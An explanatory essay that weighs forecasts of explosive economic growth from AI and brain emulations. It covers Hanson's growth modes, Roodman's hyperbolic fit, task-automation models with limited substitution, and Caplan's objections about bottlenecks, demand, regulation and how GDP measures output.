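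In a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson expects the economy to double every month or faster within five years of the start of the transition. The new mode would then last about a year before something else changed. That would be about 12 doublings, but covering all the land on Earth with thin solar panels would allow power use to double only about eight times. To last that long, the new economy would therefore have to get much more output from each unit of energy or expand into space.

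### Ancient output is mostly guesswork

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, objects in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that figures for ancient output are mostly guesses about population. The problem is worst for foraging, because Hanson's estimate for that whole era rests on three population figures, and nobody knows how steadily the population grew between them.

Small changes to these figures have large effects. A March 2000 draft of Hanson's paper, which Hal Finney (2000) discussed on a mailing list, put the foraging doubling time at 130,000 years instead of 224,000. The shorter time would lower the speed-up from foraging to farming from about 250-fold to about 140-fold.

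The starting date matters even more. If the growth from 10,000 to four million people had begun only 200,000 years ago, foragers would have doubled about every 22,000 years. Growth under farming would then have been only 24 times as fast, and the same speed-up would cut a 15-year doubling time to more than seven months.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that Hanson himself complained about De Long's population figures from before 10,000 BC, but finds that its conclusions don't depend much on them. Its main conclusion is that large increases in the growth rate are possible. Better data are unlikely to overturn this, because output clearly grows far faster now than it did under foraging or farming. The estimate of a doubling time of a few weeks depends on the exact ratio between the growth rates of two modes, which is much more sensitive to the data.

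### One accelerating curve

History may also contain no separate modes at all. In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B),

so that the growth rate is s × y^B. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero, with ever-shorter doublings that lead to infinite output at a finite date.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published this equation in 1960 as a model of world population. They fitted it to 2,000 years of estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth had slowed to about 1% a year by 2019.

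Roodman fits a more careful version to data on world output going back to 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by 46% and the next doubling takes 32% less time. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the estimated chance that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

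Roodman reads the result of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks output could grow enormously or collapse. The tiny probability doesn't include the chance that his equation is wrong.

Hanson's growth-mode models also fit better than a hyperbola. His best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004, while his own models have average errors of less than 2%. But his models each have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbola, and a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is no closer to the truth.

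In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman writes that everyone agrees the data are noisy, but almost nobody in the debate measures the quality of fit systematically. The only earlier work he found with a proper statistical model is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population.

Roodman's model predicts a distribution for each observation from the previous ones, and most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that distribution. He presents this as a good fit, but if the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of the observations would fall in that range. The historical series is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because the people who estimated ancient populations filled the gaps with smooth curves. Such data would make any smooth model look better than it should.

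Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also describes past acceleration as gradual in his post *Hyperbolic growth*. The jump that AI Impacts found around 4000 BC is evidence against a perfectly smooth curve. With Roodman's B of 0.55, a doubling that took 1,000 years should have followed one that took about 1,500 years, but AI Impacts found that the previous doubling took over 4,000. However, both results rely on the same poor population data.

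Growth modes give a particular doubling time that lasts for a while, whereas a hyperbola passes through every doubling time and reaches most of the short ones at the very end. With Roodman's B, the doubling time would fall to a year less than three years before the date of infinite output, and to a month only 11 weeks before it. We therefore can't use the curve to predict whether growth would stop speeding up at a doubling time of a year, a month or a week.

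### Slower growth since the 1950s

Recent growth fits the hyperbola badly. A reader's comment on *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy grew by almost 6% in 1955 and has since doubled about four times. Over most of history, four doublings brought a clear rise in the growth rate, but since 1955 the rate has fallen by almost half.

The writer Magnus Vinding tracks growth from one doubling to the next in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. The most recent doubling he tracks took 24 years, from 1997 to 2021. That is much longer than the 15 years Hanson uses, though the doubling after 2000 took 19 years in Roodman's data.

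In a simple hyperbola, the time left until infinity is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. To reach infinity in 2047, Roodman's date, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. If acceleration resumed today from 3.2% growth with the same B, which is an optimistic assumption, the curve would reach infinity around 2084, almost 40 years later.

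The slowdown doesn't show that the growth rate will keep falling. World output has doubled four times since 1955, while its growth rate has halved. If the economy had added the same amount of output every year, the rate would have fallen to a sixteenth. Growth has therefore been much closer to exponential than to linear.

In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, an account of his work for general readers, Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he thinks the current one may be different. If Davidson is right that the demographic transition ended the long acceleration, machines that replace workers could restart the acceleration, but without them the slowdown would continue.

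The slowdown is less of a problem for growth modes, which don't require growth to speed up within a mode, but it counts against the constant-elasticity model, in which growth should still be speeding up. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that the choice between modes and a smooth curve makes little difference in practice, because both allow for a dramatic acceleration this century. It concedes that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

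### A pattern without a cause

Neither the curve nor the sequence of modes explains why growth would speed up again. Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials implies the industrial mode already existed among our apelike ancestors and took two million years to become visible. This can't be literally true, because an economy that doubled every 15 years and made up half of world output in 1903 would have been too small to feed one person in the early fifteenth century.

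Hanson suggests instead that each mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. He also looks for activities that grew at the industrial rate before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that specialists who share their findings made industrial growth possible. However, he noticed this only in hindsight, and many fast-growing activities never change the growth rate of the whole economy.

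In Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues from the rarity of past speed-ups that identifying a feedback loop is not enough to predict another. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there could be millions of feedback loops among them, but only about five have ever led to a new growth mode. Someone who predicts that smarter machines will design still smarter ones has described one possible loop, and needs further evidence that it is one of the rare exceptions. Hanson thinks manufactured workers are a better candidate for starting a new mode, because standard growth theory already predicts that they would greatly speed up growth.

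When Finney shared *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* in 2004, he asked how it fitted with another of Hanson's essays. In that essay, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to raise growth quickly. A machine that can replace any worker might spread faster than the computer did, since companies wouldn't have to reorganise their work around it. But a doubling time of weeks would still require them to build factories, mines and power stations at that pace.

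If manufactured workers cause the next growth mode, we can also estimate its growth rate from what machines cost and how long they take to build. Today's production methods and construction times imply a doubling time of one to two years, roughly 25 to 50 times as long as the two weeks or so in Hanson's preferred model.

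## Tasks left to humans, demand and other limits

Estimates that the economy could double in a year or two assume that machines can do every task in production. If people still do some of the tasks and nothing can make up for their work, output may stop growing however many machines the economy builds. Sceptics also ask who would buy so much output and how fast regulators could approve new factories. Even if machines multiplied quickly, gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, might not rise at the same speed.

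### When a tenth of the work stays human

Suppose output Y depends on machines M and human work H, both equal to 1 at the start, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H).

Human work (H) has a weight of 10% and stays at 1. As machine work (M) grows, 0.9/M shrinks towards zero but 0.1/H stays at 0.1, so output can never exceed ten times its starting level, or about 3.3 doublings.

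| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Share of spending on human work, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 501 |

If the number of machines doubles every year, output first doubles after 14 months, again after another 17, and a third time after another 31. It never doubles a fourth time, because the tasks left to humans, which barely slow growth at first, eventually stop it.

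The last column uses an elasticity of one, as Hanson's 2001 model does. Each doubling of the machines then raises output by 87%, no matter how many there are already. In Hanson's model, leaving some work to people only slows growth, so leaving them a share of 0.05 lengthens the doubling time from 18 to 27 months.

The limit also depends on whether people can change jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines take over 90% of the tasks people once did. If everyone moves to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output can then rise 100-fold, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. Growth would average 30% a year if the 100-fold rise took about 17 years. The calculation treats machine work as practically unlimited and assumes that people who change jobs do the new work as well as anyone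 else.

### Slow sectors take a growing share of spending

In the table, spending on human work rises from 10% of the total to 99%, although people do no more work than before. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this pattern to Baumol's cost disease. When one sector improves quickly, its products get cheaper. If people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, the sector's share of spending falls, and sectors that improve slowly take up more of the economy. Agriculture's share has fallen in this way, and so has manufacturing's in many countries.

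Automation works in the opposite direction, because each task that machines take over adds to their share. Even so, growth can remain ordinary when automation is nearly complete. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income even when they do almost none of the tasks.

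### What past automation contributed to growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how these forces have worked in the American economy since 1950. In its model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the scarcest tasks limit output even more tightly than in the example above.

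The model requires data on how many tasks machines had taken over, and no such statistics exist. The researchers therefore had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The researchers also assume that companies first automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour.

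They find that machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. As in Hanson's model of gradual automation, replacing a person with a machine brings no immediate gain. The benefit comes later because the machine keeps improving, whereas the person would not have.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. Productivity, meaning output relative to the capital and labour used, would have grown 87% less up to 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have helped less and less as those tasks became a negligible part of costs.

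The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and the paper describes its numbers as preliminary. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as the AI tool estimated, the gap between machine and human improvement would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

If the model is roughly right, output per person grows about 1.4 times as fast as machines take over the remaining human tasks, provided machines' share of income is steady. To double output per person every two years, machines would have to take over more than a fifth of those tasks each year. To double it every year, they would have to take over almost two-fifths. Since 1950 they have taken over an average of 1.7% a year.

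The same logic limits the effect of automating only some kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti consider infinitely productive machines that do all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. In their model, output would rise by just under a fifth. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for physical tasks, output would rise by nearly half, still less than a doubling.

Two simulations of the future assume that automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the tasks. Both simulations treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation,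 so they don't cover a machine that can do any human job from the day it goes on sale.

Jones and Tonetti take their elasticity of 0.3 from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks should be no higher. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on another review, which gives 0.45 to 0.87. Using 0.3 would reduce their 100-fold increase to 27-fold, which is still almost five doublings. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how quickly automation happens than on the exact elasticity.

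### Caplan's objection to monthly doublings

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), calls Hanson's monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. Even if brain emulations existed, he expects hundreds of bottlenecks. He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent such fast growth, and that even the most welcoming governments have many other regulations. He also expects shortages of natural resources and good locations. If emulations turned out to be bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed.

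Caplan also criticizes Hanson's argument from 3D printers. Hanson notes that some printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan is right to give this argument little credence because, like the comparison of factories by weight, it leaves out the equipment that supplies the materials.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same objection would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects the rewards to be large enough that people will overcome them again, since fast growth could let one city or nation dominate the world.

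In another response on Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because larger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He considers one-in-a-million odds of monthly doubling generous, even if emulations arrive. He guesses that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree, though he didn't survey them. In a shorter Econlib post, he says the world economy will never double in a year either.

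Hanson's historical reply shows that obstacles can be overcome, but not that this happens quickly. In his own model, the change from foraging to farming took more than two thousand years. Caplan names many obstacles but doesn't estimate how long any would last, so his argument supports no particular doubling time. After reading the shorter post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him which part of the infrastructure no technology could double within a year. Probably the best answer, which Caplan gave in his first post, is a task that only people can do, since nobody can double the number of trained adults in a year.

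### Who would buy the output

Fast growth could also fail if too few people have money to spend. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column from the Office of Senator Sanders, raises the concern that profits will go to fewer and fewer owners while most Americans can no longer afford what AI produces.

The economist Alex Imas illustrates the problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where a hundred workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, and the workers lose their wages. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day although its machines could supply 10,000.

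In Imas's numerical version, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and people buy only slightly more when prices fall. Output falls by almost half. This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, investment would have to rise from 15% to over half of output to keep output at its old level. He thinks that is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects.

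An economy that can manufacture its workers would still have profitable projects to invest in. In Hanson's 2001 model, investment earns 47% a year after automation and takes up about three-quarters of output. At such returns, owners who already have all the consumer goods they want would still buy steel mills and robot factories, which would sell most of their output to each other.

When a reader of Caplan's review asked what emulations would produce and why, Hanson replied on Econlib that they would mostly produce what they need to keep running, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. That answer holds if machine workers have their own incomes. If people own the machines and keep all the income, demand depends on what the owners want. They might invest to consume more later, or because they fear falling behind a rival. A country that wants to stay stronger than its neighbour can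 use more steel and power even if its citizens want no more goods.

Most people are also far from having all they want. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without any new kind of product. But people need income to buy more. Imas suggests a public fund that owns shares in the machines and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's state fund does with oil money. He concludes that output is unlikely to fall, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of forecasts. The objection is therefore most serious if the machines belong to a few owners who have little interest in consuming or competing.

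### Regulation and the speed of human decisions

Governments could slow growth in several ways. Erdil and Besiroglu list limits on large training runs, copyright rules that keep data from AI developers, and bans on using AI without human supervision in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. Such bans could make human labour a bottleneck. If the law reserved a tenth of the work in the example above for people, output could rise only tenfold, even if machines could do everything.

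Large computing centres are easy to find, which makes AI easier to regulate, but better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training a capable system, so regulators would have to watch more and more people. Governments would also be reluctant to restrain a technology that could give their rivals a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which countries observe imperfectly, and consider it unlikely to block explosive growth.

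Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s it banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out. The example shows that people can evade bans, but it leaves open whether rules can cause decades of delay. A delay that hardly matters in a history of industry is long compared with a doubling time of one year.

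Ordinary permits can slow growth even without an international agreement. Suppose a planning office takes a year to approve a factory. If the economy doubles every two years, it grows by 41% during that year, so companies can apply early. If it doubles every month, it becomes 4,096 times as large, and the office would have to judge plans for an economy that nobody can yet imagine.

The number of decisions matters as much as the time each one takes. If officials can approve only a fixed number of equally sized factories a year, the economy adds the same amount every year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Standard designs and larger sites would help, but not indefinitely. A reader's comment on Econlib (2010) similarly argues that society as a whole can adopt new technology only so fast.

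Machines could make the decisions instead. A commenter on Caplan's shorter post expects emulations to conduct their politics a thousand times faster than people do. Growth would then depend on whether people were willing to hand over that authority, a political choice that none of the engineering estimates includes.

### When machines double but GDP does not

Statistical offices measure real output growth by adding up the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. They update the weights as prices change, so a product that becomes abundant and cheap counts for less and less.

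In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose machines double every year for ten years. By the tenth year, people spend less than 2% of their money on what machines make, so that year's doubling raises measured output by under 1%. Over the ten years, machines increase 1,024-fold and output about tenfold. If statisticians kept the original prices as weights, they would report that output had grown about 920-fold. The tenfold figure, which uses updated prices, is closer to what the extra goods are worth to the people who buy them.

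Computers already show this on a small scale. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. Imas notes that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't buy 40,000 times as much.

Slow GDP growth therefore doesn't have to mean that little has changed. Coey (2025) warns against this inference because growth can stall when the fastest-growing sectors produce so much that their prices collapse. A reader of Caplan's review imagines that in 2116 people are about eight times as rich as today, measured by the price of food, but a robot butler costs as much as a washing machine and a restaurant meal costs little more than cooking. It is hard to say whether that economy has grown eightfold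 or far more.

GDP would also depend on how statisticians classify emulations. If they treat an emulation as a person, the electricity that runs it is consumption and counts towards GDP. If they treat it as equipment, the electricity is a cost of producing something else. In that case, the population of emulations could double many times, but GDP would include only what they produced for people or added to the stock of capital.

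GDP can still double quickly when new machines make up most of the economy's output and their relative prices stay steady. This happens in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, where machines and output grow together. Output grows more slowly than the stock of machines when the economy spends most of its money on things that machines can't make.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Recent forecasts and models imply doubling times that differ by more than a factor of ten. The first two rows of the table add the estimated effect to current world growth of 3.2% a year.

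| Forecast or model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), next decade | less than 0.1 points extra | 21 to 22 years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), next decade | 0.7 points extra | 18 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI like past automation, 2075 | 2.5%, per person | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines like computers, 2040 | almost 10%, per person | about 7 years |
| Caplan, if brain emulations exist | less than twice the present rate | over 11 years |
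| Erdil and Besiroglu, about even odds by 2100 | over 30% | under 2.6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's model with $15,000 workers | 0.39 a year, continuous | 21 months |

Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's productivity estimate and the reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel as the two sides of a dispute over the data. Imas describes a wider collection of forecasts, all of them positive, in which economists are mostly at the low end and technologists at the high end. Elon Musk, for instance, predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months.

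Some of these people may not disagree, because AI could add almost nothing to growth before 2034 and still double the economy every two years in 2080. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, while the even odds extend to the end of the century. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu also makes fast growth conditional on AI that can flexibly replace people across a broad range of tasks.

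In *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It), Caplan grants that machines can do human work but still expects only a few extra percentage points of growth a year. He and Hanson disagree about how fast institutions and supply chains can change, and neither has measured it.

Jones and Tonetti differ from Erdil and Besiroglu mainly over how long people will keep essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if machines improve fast enough and eventually take over every task. Growth rates may not resolve this disagreement soon, because in their slower simulation the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or leave 3% of them to people.
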